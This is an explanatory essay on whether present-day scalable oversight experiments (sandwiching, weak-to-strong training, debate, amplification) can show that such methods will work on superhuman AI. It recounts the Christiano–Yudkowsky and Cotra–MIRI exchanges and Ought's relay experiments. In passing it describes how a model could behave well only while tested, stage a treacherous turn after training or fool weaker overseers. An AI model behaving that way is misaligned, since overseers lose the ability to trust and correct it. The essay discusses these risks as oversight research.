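# Which experimental results would change minds about scalable oversight

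## The experiments, the two camps, and when a result counts as evidence

Scalable oversight is a family of AI safety methods that aim to let a weaker supervisor, usually a human, provide accurate judgments or training signals for a more capable AI system. Companies train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more common. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether such code follows their instructions or is safe to run, so their ratings would reward code that looks right.

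Since 2018, researchers have proposed several methods of scalable oversight and tested them on existing models, but they disagree about what the results prove. Some think that if a method works today, there is some reason to trust it with models more capable than their overseers. Others think those models will differ in exactly the ways that determine whether the method works. Only a few people on either side said before the experiments which results would change their minds, which makes the dispute harder to settle.

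### A model that gives medical advice

Medicine illustrates the difficulty because many people already ask chatbots medical questions whose answers they cannot check. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now older models), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

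Some of that loss happened because users left out symptoms. The rest looks more like a failure of oversight. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that users wrote down, 38.7% were correct, so users had hardly filtered the suggestions.

Bean and colleagues could calculate these figures because seven doctors had fixed the answers beforehand. Three agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others listed the relevant conditions. If a model diagnoses better than any doctor, then where it contradicts the doctors it may be right, or it may be wrong in a way that none of them would notice, and there is no answer key to show which. Experimenters could wait and count who recovers, but that is slow, and it doesn't help with advice whose harm comes late or cannot be undone. Burns and colleagues acknowledge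 in a footnote that experimenters will not have true labels for tasks that humans cannot evaluate.

Superhuman skill alone does not create this problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of the board game Go. A novice cannot judge an individual move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than people, but can count the score when the game ends. Medical advice, research judgment and many other tasks have no final score to check.

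Researchers therefore run analogy experiments, in which a weak supervisor today stands in for humanity and a stronger model stands in for superhuman AI. The experimenters know the correct answers. Most of this work uses one of three designs.

### Sandwiching, weak-to-strong training and debate

Sandwiching experiments use a model whose ability falls between that of non-experts and experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic developed the design from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Non-experts try to get reliable performance from a model that knows more than they do. In the medical version, people without clinical training must get sound advice from a language model without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. They adjust their approach until they are convinced that it works. Experts join only then,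 to compare the outcome with what careful expert supervision would have produced. If the non-experts were wrong, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. The eventual goal is a method that succeeds on the first attempt without experts to correct it, since a superhuman system will put everyone in the non-experts' position. In practice, an existing answer key often replaces the experts, which makes the experiment cheaper but limits what it can establish. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who order software in plain language and cannot verify the resulting program.

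Weak-to-strong training uses a small model in place of human supervisors. Burns and colleagues first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those flawed labels, and another copy of the larger model on the correct labels to see what it could do with perfect supervision. The hope is that the larger model already has a good grasp of the task from its earlier training, so that even poor labels will draw out what it knows instead of teaching it the small model's mistakes. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the larger model outperforms the small one that labelled its data. In *Scalable Reward Learning*, Hase separates this approach from scalable oversight proper, because oversight methods improve the evaluation, whereas weak-to-strong training leaves it poor and relies on the larger model to generalize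 correctly. However, the two face the same problem of evidence, and the same people argue about both.

The usual measure of success in weak-to-strong experiments is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The baseline is the weak supervisor's score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels. Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, and the large model gets 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the small model's labels. The PGR is then (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. The ratio doesn't show how large the gap is. Scores of 88%, 89% and 90% also give 0.5, even though the student beats its supervisor by only one percentage point. And because the ceiling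 requires correct labels, nobody can compute a PGR for the case that motivates the research, where those labels aren't available.

Values vary widely with the method. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days. On the invented scores above, those values would correspond to 66.9% and 89.1%.

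In debate, proposed by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning. In their example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of objection and reply to its end, rather than survey everything that bears on the choice. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They add that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

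Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. They also have to make the judge weaker than the debaters. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University did this by letting the debaters, but not the judge, read a source text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) relied on a difference in ability instead. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, in three turns of at most 100 words each, before judges who were either lay people or less capable models. A judge who can't follow an argument is closer to the position people worry humans will be in than a judge who could understand a missing document if given it, but a lack of ability is harder to measure and control.

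### Theorists and empiricists

People who argue over these experiments fall into two loose camps. Theorists judge oversight proposals mainly by argument about very capable systems, and doubt that present experiments settle much. Many of them have worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Evan Hubinger, who later moved to Anthropic, both commented on proposed oversight experiments in 2021. One worry in this camp is that a sufficiently capable system could behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, in which case success with weaker systems would not carry over.

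Empiricists judge the proposals mainly by experiments on existing systems. The main groups have been at OpenAI (Collin Burns, Jan Leike), Anthropic (Samuel Bowman, Jared Kaplan), Google DeepMind (Zachary Kenton) and New York University (Julian Michael, Alicia Parrish). They do not think their experiments reproduce the whole problem. Bowman and colleagues wrote that sandwiching would give experience with many "though not all" of the problem's challenges.

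Paul Christiano belongs partly to both camps. In his theoretical work, he proposes a training procedure, looks for any plausible case in which it would fail, and repairs it. By that standard an experiment can reveal a failure but can hardly show that a procedure works, because the procedure might still fail on models that weren't tested. He also devised amplification, which builds a more capable overseer by having many copies of a weaker one split up a question. But he co-wrote the debate proposal, which calls for experiments, and at OpenAI he led early work on training language models from human feedback.

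Geoffrey Irving is also hard to place. He was the first author of the debate proposal, and he now works at the UK's AI Security Institute, where he and three colleagues wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned, because nobody can safely put it in a position to do serious harm and watch. Researchers have to study proxies and then judge how relevant the results are, which the paper counts among the tasks that people get systematically wrong. Much of the disagreement between theorists and empiricists is about this judgment of relevance, and putting numbers on it helps.

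### What makes a result diagnostic

Suppose a reader gives an oversight method a 20% chance of working on superhuman AI, and a laboratory is about to test it on present models. The reader thinks the test has a 95% chance of succeeding if the method will work on superhuman AI. If it won't, the reader still gives the test a 90% chance, because present models lack whatever will eventually break the method.

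The reader therefore expects success with probability 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.91. Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of 0.19 / 0.91, or about 21%, if the test succeeds, and 0.01 / 0.09, or about 11%, if it fails. Failure changes the estimate more because of the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is if one view is right than if the rival view is right. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.90 for success, barely above 1, and 0.05 / 0.10 for failure, which halves the odds.

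So this reader can shrug at a success and still take a failure seriously, without any inconsistency. It would be inconsistent to shrug at both while claiming that the experiment was informative. Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference, as these equally invented cases show, all starting from 20%:

| What the reader believes about the test | Success if the method will work | Success if it will not | Estimate after success | Estimate after failure |
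|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed methods nearly always pass | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |
| Doomed methods usually fail | 95% | 30% | 44% | 2% |
| The models are too crude for a fair trial | 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |

The readers in the top two rows agree about the method's prospects and about how a good method would perform. They differ only on how often a doomed method would pass, and one success leaves them at 21% and 44%. The doomed method's pass rate is therefore a good candidate for a crux, a claim where changing your mind about it would also change your mind about the larger dispute. Cruxes can also concern the method itself. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, treat debate's viability as depending on whether it is easier to persuade people of truths than of falsehoods.

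When each success has a weak likelihood ratio, accumulating more of them raises confidence slowly. Ten successes of the kind in the top row would raise a probability of 20% to about 30%, and only if they were independent. They would not be independent if all ten used models that lack the same dangerous property. Bowkis and colleagues make the general point that safety results share assumptions and methods, so their errors are correlated, and anyone who treats the results as independent will be overconfident.

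A better approach is to design a test that a method that won't scale would probably fail. Debate helps with this because, as Bowman and colleagues noticed, the debater assigned the wrong answer is under pressure to mislead, so even a normally helpful model gives the judge a realistic adversary. It also helps to vary the capability gap between supervisor and system, since a trend is better evidence about the superhuman case than a single success. Joshua Engels and colleagues did this in 2025 with four oversight games. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), success rates fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

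A failure means little if a good method could easily have failed for some mundane reason, as the bottom row of the table illustrates. Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods their AI agents had found on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspected a fault in how they had applied the method and listed variants they had not tried. They may well be right, but an explanation offered after the result is hard to weigh, because almost any failed experiment has some untried variant.

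This is a reason to write predictions down before the experiment. A useful prediction has to specify which models, supervisors and questions the experiment will use. It needs a threshold for success, so that nobody can argue afterwards about whether a modest gain counts. It needs a probability, because someone who was 95% confident should be penalized more for being wrong than someone who was 55% confident. It also has to state what the person making it will conclude from each outcome.

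The central claim about debate, on its own, has none of the four. A complete prediction, again invented, might read: lay judges who watch two copies of a named model debate 200 medical scenarios will agree with a panel of doctors at least 85% of the time; the forecaster gives this a 60% chance, and will halve their estimated probability that debate can supervise superhuman systems if agreement is below 70%. Preregistration, which Bean and colleagues used for their medical study, normally covers the experiment and the planned analysis, but not a probability or a commitment about what the researchers will believe afterwards.

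That last commitment is easy to overlook because a forecast can look complete without it. In the top row of the table, the sceptical reader gives the laboratory a 91% chance of success, and an enthusiast might give the same figure. If both publish only the forecast, both will turn out right, and neither will learn anything about the other's view.

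## The 2018 dispute over amplification, and the experiment that was never agreed

In 2018 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether Christiano's amplification could work. They tried to identify where they disagreed by naming a task that one of them thought impossible. Christiano suggested an experiment, but they never agreed on one that anybody could run.

### How amplification would work

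Ought, a research nonprofit with Christiano on its board, introduced the idea in *Factored Cognition* with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to work on something and may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. The copies are as capable and motivated as you are and also get 15 minutes each, but they run so fast that you see their answers immediately. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, the two layers of helpers put about 2,500 hours of thought into your answer. A third layer brings the total to about 250,000 hours, although nobody has worked for more than 15 minutes.

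Answering many questions this way would be impractical. Christiano therefore combines amplification with distillation, which trains a model to give the answers the whole tree would have given, but much faster. Copies of that model then serve as the helpers in the next round, so a small tree of them can do the work of a far larger tree of people. Repeating the two steps is supposed to produce a model much more capable than the person it started from.

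The hope is that the result stays safe because people approved each kind of step that produced it. In his talk *Factored Cognition* (2018), Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought said that a bad outcome would have to come from a sequence of reasoning steps that humans endorsed. He called this far from a guarantee, but a better starting point than rewarding a system for its results without observing its reasoning.

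### Good people running a program they don't understand

Yudkowsky thought this hope depended on an unstated assumption. His criticism appeared in May 2018 in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. He began with a point he expected Christiano to accept, that a system may not be aligned as a whole even if every part of it is aligned, in the sense of trying to do what people want.

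Yudkowsky used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room to show why. A person who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, producing replies in Chinese without understanding any of them. Yudkowsky was willing to say that the room as a whole understands Chinese, but if the conversation is about ordering food, the person inside has no way to get a dish they like. In the same way, decent people who each operate one element of a computer do not make its program decent. Letting them refuse a step would not help much, because they could not tell which steps were harmful.

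Christiano had described to Yudkowsky a system of people who each live for a single day and pass messages to one another, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". In his view, an agent's good intentions apply only to what the agent understands, so if the bureaucracy understands something that no person in it does, nobody's good intentions apply to it.

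Christiano answered that he wasn't relying on aligned parts to make an aligned whole. He thinks misalignment results from specific optimization pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimization, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could together carry out an unaligned search, and that amplification would fail if that were the only way to improve capability. He had also challenged Yudkowsky to name something such a system couldn't do.

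### The agents who live for one day

Yudkowsky cited the invention of Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that accounts for how the slope of the error changes as the parameters change, without writing out the full table of second derivatives (the Hessian). For a network with a million parameters, that table would have a trillion entries.

The agents who must invent it are intelligent but start out knowing only concrete arithmetic. Each can get as far as algebra by the end of its day, and is then gone. Its successor starts again from arithmetic. Yudkowsky chose the method because he could think of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough for someone to use it in an engineering design. Acceleration gives people some grasp of a second derivative, but he saw no equivalent here. (He acknowledged that the example was slightly obsolete, since nobody used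 the method any more.)

Suppose one of these agents leaves notes about rates of change. Its successor spends most of the day learning math up to algebra, then reads the notes in the evening. If it can understand them, these agents could learn some calculus in a day after all. If it can't, it may still be able to apply a rule from the notes and write down the result. A long enough chain of agents could carry out any computation this way. But then the agents are merely running a program contained in the notes, and somebody has to explain who wrote it. Yudkowsky compared an agent in this position to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer.

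In a middle case, the agents might split calculus into pieces that can each be learned in a day, with each agent mastering one piece and relying on summaries of the rest, as engineers often use results they couldn't derive. It is hard to say whether the agents would then understand enough for their intentions to govern the whole system, and Yudkowsky gave no test for this.

The condition against blindly running a program is necessary, though. Stuhlmüller noted that a tree of questions and answers can implement any algorithm, so if it can't solve a problem, the difficulty is in finding the right program through short tasks. Later in 2018, Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, showed that running a program this way takes little understanding. Ought's December *Progress update* (2018) reports that he evaluated two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, by answering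 questions, and that the recorded answers were enough to automate the evaluation of every other expression. Such a system could run a program for Hessian-free optimization even if none of its contributors could invent one.

Yudkowsky was therefore making two claims. The first was that short-lived agents who understand what they are doing could not produce the invention. The second was that if the system did produce it, by running something the agents didn't understand, the agents' goodness would not carry over. Volunteers working on puzzles could provide some evidence about the first claim, but the second would remain open even if they solved every puzzle.

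### What each man said would move him

Christiano replied that the one obvious way he saw to convince Yudkowsky was to "actually run the experiment", but he first wanted Yudkowsky to say more precisely what he expected to work and not to work. He ruled out the literal example because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought amplification could do things that seemed to him even harder, but he did not understand Yudkowsky's view well enough to know whether Yudkowsky would agree. He took the underlying dispute to be about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and he hoped to find simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed.

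Christiano also wrote that he would change his mind, and be largely convinced that he was doomed, if Yudkowsky could persuade him that either of the two parts of his solution was impossible. The solution addressed a problem that Yudkowsky had illustrated with a program that solves a Rubik's cube and also manipulates the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. It is easy to check that the program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else. The first part, informed oversight, would give a smarter overseer enough insight into an agent's thinking to notice when it had chosen an action for a harmful side effect. The second, reliability, would mean finding the situations in which an agent was likely to behave badly, or establishing that it would not.

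This is a crux in the full sense, but it is hard to test with an experiment. A failed attempt at informed oversight shows only that one technique failed on one system. Showing that no technique could succeed would require an argument, possibly a proof, and Christiano did not say how many failures would make him suspect that none could.

Yudkowsky also said what would make him start to take a practical interest in amplification. Among other things, he would have to believe that imperfect imitations of people would keep the originals' goodness, and that enough of them together could think well enough to avert disaster while the whole system kept their alignment. He also needed a way to trust the powerful AIs that would do the imitating. He thought a system 20 times slower than its competitors might be tolerable, but not one a million times slower. Christiano was stricter, and thought even a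 tenfold slowdown was almost totally doomed. These figures apply to a finished system competing with other AI projects, and neither man used them to predict the result of anything people could try in 2018.

### Ought's experiments with people

The closest experiments came from Ought, which studied whether people can break complex thinking into small, meaningful pieces, an approach it called factored cognition. One of the challenge problems in Stuhlmüller's talk resembles Yudkowsky's. A group must solve a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook, with no member spending more than 15 minutes on it. An ordinary reader would have solved many easier problems and learned concepts along the way. The group would have to replace all that learning with something explicit, and Stuhlmüller admitted it was not entirely clear to him how.

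Ought's *Progress update* (July 2018) reported no serious experiments yet, only informal trials with single users. The multi-user experiments that followed used easier material. In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with a web app called Mosaic, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In all but one session, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, by splitting the questions into subquestions. They usually had 90 seconds for each piece.

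A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few questions. Ought concluded that the time limit made people work frantically, and became more optimistic about limiting how much they could read and write. It also introduced "oracles", participants with the full background who would directly answer the subquestions that were least informative about decomposition. Ought was confident its participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time. It judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and thought the experiments had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

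*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the better-known experiment, the relay, in full. From September to November 2018, programmers took turns working on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and code editor before a new player took over. The website could check the final answer automatically. Altogether, 103 players spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

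Solving four out of 40 problems is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because many of the problems got little more total work than a single person would have needed. One player working alone would have taken 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In December 2018, slightly before the final totals, Ought counted 281 attempts, which is about seven attempts, or 70 minutes, per problem, and 15 of the 40 problems had fewer than five attempts. Even a method with no overhead would have left some of them unsolved. Ought had no comparison group working alone, and it noted that some players could not have solved the problems under any conditions.

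The individual chains are more informative about what goes wrong. On one problem, 41 players in a row failed to correct a one-line bug, probably because ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find the error. Another group got within a hundred-millionth of the right answer. One player recalled sometimes spending the whole turn reading a ten-page document with no clear next step. The same player made the most progress when the previous player had left a job that could be done without understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

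Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than ordinary work on such problems. In a comment under the write-up, the project's leader said there was not much to conclude about the larger scientific question, because the problems, the teams or the software could have been at fault. Ought had described both sets of experiments as exploratory from the start, and did not intend them as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

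### Wentworth's verdict, and the replies

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, drew a much stronger conclusion in a 2022 essay that he labelled a one-sided rant. He argued that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people already knows that humans are bad at dividing up cognitive work, and he thought Ought's results were exactly what anyone with that experience would expect. A relay participant had told him that the shared documents were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

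Wentworth thought this story basically matched the official write-up, but it matches only partly. On one problem that Goldhaber and Evans describe, players quickly built on their predecessors' work and reached the right answer. On another, seven people made cumulative progress but didn't finish.

Wentworth also said that he had expected the failure. He recalled that Christiano told him about an upcoming Ought experiment in the summer of 2019, and that he asked what the fallback would be when it inevitably failed. Christiano answered that he would go back to more foundational research, and according to Wentworth he had done so by 2022. This would be a rare case of someone saying in advance how they would change course and then doing it. However, the relay ended in November 2018 and Ought published the main numbers that December, so Wentworth's forecast either came after the relay or concerned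 a different experiment. By mid-2019 Ought was expanding tests in which people judged experts' arguments piece by piece. In January 2020 it reported that this method caught some invalid arguments but was brittle, since participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Wentworth did not quote Christiano as saying that any of these results caused him to change his research.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was more hopeful about factored cognition, had a better-documented forecast. He reproduced a Facebook comment that he said he had written before anyone played the relay. It predicted that one Project Euler problem would take more than 50 times as long by relay as it would take him alone, or over 250 hours and 1,500 players. He thought a 45-minute problem much more feasible, perhaps because the fifth player would ignore the first four and work it out. Wentworth congratulated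 him on a correct prediction. But if Shah could foresee poor results and stay hopeful, such results were likely on both men's views and gave little evidence for one over the other.

Shah was hopeful because AI systems differ from people. Copies of one model have no office politics. A team can work out a sophisticated protocol once and give it to every copy, whereas a human organisation has to teach it to each employee. After 100 rounds in which each agent may ask two subquestions, the system approximates a bureaucracy of 2<sup>100</sup> agents, which no human institution resembles. Wentworth accepted the argument about protocols and said testing it on humans should be a high priority. He rejected the argument from size because, in his experience, bureaucracies get worse as they grow.

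Wei Dai, another participant, told Wentworth that in the economic models he knew, most of the inefficiency of organisations comes from members having different interests, so identical and well-meaning helpers might avoid it. Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who broadly wanted the same thing. He added a problem specific to large trees. A helper far down the tree might return a message claiming that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive, each level passes it up whether or not it is true, and in a very large tree only the most persuasive messages reach the top. This is close to Yudkowsky's worry because it describes a search that no participant intends.

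When a commenter asked what would change his mind, Wentworth said he might change it if he learned that the coordination failures he had collected from business and everyday life had not happened or were extremely unusual. He did not name an experimental result, though he had already extended his prediction to sandwiching, arguing that a business owner and a lawyer rarely draft as good a contract as a business owner who knows the law.

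### What a shared test would have needed

Ought's experiments did not meet the 2018 challenge, and Ought never claimed they did. Yudkowsky's agents must together acquire a concept that none of them has time to learn alone, whereas the relay players were programmers, some of whom could already have solved the problems by themselves. As in his example, the players worked in sequence and saw only what their predecessors had left. But a complete success would have shown only that people can pass on work they were already able to do, and a failure was weak evidence against the idea because each problem received so little time. Neither result would have tested the claim that good intentions fail to carry over.

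A closer test might recruit several hundred pupils who know algebra but no calculus, give each of them one hour, and ask them collectively to solve a problem that requires calculus. The organisers would supply no procedure, so the pupils would have to devise their own. To test whether the pupils' understanding affected the result, the organisers could secretly replace some of the notes passed between them with instructions serving a different goal and see whether later pupils noticed. Yudkowsky and Christiano would each have had to give a probability of success and say beforehand what they would count as blindly running a program. No such agreement can be found in the 2018 exchange or afterwards.

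Even with a careful design, the two sides might have made nearly the same forecast. Christiano's argument depends on enormous trees, so he could reasonably have expected a few hundred pupils to fail. The three layers of helpers described earlier would have cost about $6 million at $25 an hour, the rate Ought was paying its contractors in 2019, when its whole budget was around $1 million a year.

Language models make large trees much easier to run, and EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried decomposition with GPT-3 on arithmetic that the model could not otherwise do. But people have known for centuries how to break arithmetic into steps, so the system did not have to invent anything. A current model would also be a poor stand-in for Yudkowsky's agents, because it has been trained on calculus textbooks. Someone would first have to train a capable model without that knowledge.

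## Sandwiching: what MIRI researchers accepted as a test, and what was found

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed the experiments now called sandwiching. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at MIRI, commented on a draft in early March. In his comments Yudkowsky, a sceptic, described an oversight experiment that people could run on existing models, which no sceptic had done in the 2018 dispute.

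### What Cotra proposed

Cotra started from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. It had been trained on a great deal of medical writing, and she suspected it could give better advice about an illness than strangers on Reddit. But when asked for advice, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. She wanted researchers to look for gaps like this between how useful a model could be and how useful they could get it to be, and to close them without making the model larger. She was interested in tasks that no simple program can score, such as giving advice.

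In Cotra's version of sandwiching, experts first train a model on such a task with demonstrations and feedback, and the non-experts must then reach the standard this sets. In one example, software engineers train a model to write short functions, and people who can't program try to match the result. In another, the experts are fluent in English and French, and the non-experts know only one of the languages and perhaps have a dictionary for the other. The non-experts may use other models as assistants, divide the work among many people, or have the model explain itself in simpler terms, but nothing they use may come from the experts. Cotra also wanted an argument or evidence that the method wouldn't need much more human effort if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger.

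She expected this work to build practical skill in collecting human judgments and to make AI systems more helpful in the years before superintelligence. She thought between a third and three quarters of the work's value came from the chance that it would uncover or verify a lasting solution to alignment.

That last benefit is most exposed to the first objection she anticipated, the treacherous turn, in which a power-seeking model behaves helpfully until it knows its training is over and then causes a catastrophe. Practice with GPT-3 on medical advice would not reveal this. Cotra conceded the weakness, but pointed out that most other practical research didn't address treachery either, and that a large share of the risk came from more mundane failures. She also thought minor treachery would probably appear before the full-blown kind, so researchers could look for it and study it. That argument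 assumes early cases resemble later ones, which is disputed.

Cotra also anticipated the objection that sandwiching was just product development. She answered that a company would hire the best overseers it could find, whereas sandwiching deliberately does without them. Some people wanted experiments designed specifically to test Christiano's ideas. She replied that few people understood them well enough to design such a test, and that his whole plan might change within a year or two. She may have been right, but this left the best-known theoretical proposal without a fixed version that anyone could register a prediction about.

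### The version Yudkowsky found interesting

Yudkowsky liked the proposal mainly because it highlighted that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking or how to make it apply its medical knowledge. He had more hope for methods that looked inside the model than for ones that acted on it from outside, and he saw sandwiching as a different and in some ways much more ambitious project. But some inputs fool people, and he thought sandwiching might lead to the important problem of how people can avoid being fooled when they use a system that is better than they are at finding inputs.

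He suggested testing this with a system that does not fool easily fooled people, in a domain where harder-to-fool people can check its answers. In medicine, for instance, lay people would supervise the system, and doctors would then look for wrong answers that the lay people had accepted. He added that the researchers must not try too many times, and that the system must not be too capable or anticipate that harder-to-fool people will check its answers. The check would be unreliable without these conditions, but each also limits what a success could show.

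The limit on attempts guards against passing by luck. If researchers independently try ten worthless methods, each with a 10% chance of getting past the doctors, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Repeated checking also favours methods whose failures the doctors happen to miss. This is a problem for sandwiching, which relies on repeated revision. Researchers could keep a new subject and a new panel of experts for a single final trial, but a method that needed many rounds of correction first would still be some way from working the first time on a superhuman system.

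The system has to be weak enough for doctors to catch its errors; otherwise their approval means nothing. A success would therefore show only that the method protects lay people from a system whose errors doctors can still catch. It would take a separate argument to show that the method keeps working when doctors can't catch them.

A system that expects doctors to check its answers has a reason to be accurate during the test, whatever it would do unchecked. Researchers can avoid this by using a system that doesn't think about who will check it, but the result then applies to systems of that kind, and a superhuman system might well think about it.

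A sceptic who accepts all this would expect many methods to pass the test and later fail against stronger systems, and so should learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. If lay people using the method are still fooled by a system too weak to fool doctors, there is little reason to expect the method to work against a stronger one. This is an inference from Yudkowsky's conditions, as he didn't give a probability of success or say what he would conclude from either outcome.

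Cotra had assumed that techniques that worked in sandwiching experiments had a good chance of still working once models surpassed every expert. Yudkowsky replied that this kind of thought needs careful hedging "on pain of undignified planetary extinction". He wanted researchers who reported a success to list explicitly the conditions that had held in their experiment and might have been necessary for that success. For example, the system might have been unable to model human psychology in detail. The researchers might have applied only a little optimization, or tested the system in the same environment in which they trained it, whereas a powerful AI would change its environment.

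### Two changes of mind, neither caused by an experiment

Hubinger initially thought other work would be more valuable. He cared most about getting models to share all the information they have, and expected that building a useful medical adviser would mostly involve engineering specific to medicine. He suggested asking researchers to make GPT-3 give honest answers instead. Cotra replied that they would then mostly correct errors that people could easily notice, when the interesting part was getting the model to do something better than its overseers. Hubinger said he hadn't considered this and was now more convinced that her proposal was a good idea, although he still worried about "a lot of useless product engineering".

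In the same exchange, Cotra said that Christiano was probably attempting something impossible, because he assumed a system would be unsafe unless he had an argument in advance that it was safe. Hubinger agreed that it was probably impossible, and called this one of his biggest cruxes with Christiano. The disagreement affects how useful experiments are, because without a general guarantee, safety depends partly on how models actually behave. Cotra thought a less demanding approach might work well enough in that case. Hubinger still wanted people to investigate how far Christiano's approach could go, but neither he nor Cotra named an experimental result that would show whether a guarantee was possible.

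Cotra, who worked in the same small field, also changed her mind about what MIRI thought. Her draft said that most MIRI researchers probably considered this kind of work very unpromising or even harmful, and that MIRI thought nearly all research done elsewhere was close to useless. When she asked Yudkowsky, he objected that this seemed unfair. He said that every year or two he asked Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, whether Olah had all the funding he could use. He later added that if a proposal looked as good as OpenAI's 2020 work on training models to summarize, and Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund it, MIRI might pay for it directly. Cotra admitted she had been wrong and rewrote the passage to say that he had "cautious relative optimism" about this kind of work, compared with other alignment work outside MIRI. He endorsed the new wording.

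John Wentworth made the most explicit forecast after publication, giving an 80% probability that nobody could solve the sandwiching problem in a way that generalizes across domains without major conceptual progress on alignment. He still thought attempts were worthwhile, because they might fail in ways that led to such progress. Cotra thought he might be right that it would be hard, but said people had done too little work on the problem so far to know whether it was "pretty easy" or "very hard".

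Wentworth's forecast includes a probability, unlike most statements in this dispute, but no deadline. It also leaves undefined how many domains a method must cover, how close to the experts it must come, and what would count as major progress. If a method worked in four subjects and used one new idea, both of them could claim to have been right. Wentworth also predicted that many readers would miss the requirement that made the problem interesting, which was that experts and their data be completely absent from training. Cotra agreed that she should have stressed it more.

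### Exam questions and a chatbot

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment explicitly built on the proposal. They used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. One set, MMLU, consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. The other, QuALITY, tests comprehension of stories about 5,000 words long. A story would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. Participants could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained to be a helpful assistant.

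Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group for being too good. Without the model, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, so neither was a non-expert in the required sense. The results for the remaining four in each group were:

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
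|---|---|---|
| One person without the model | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| The model, with the best automatic prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

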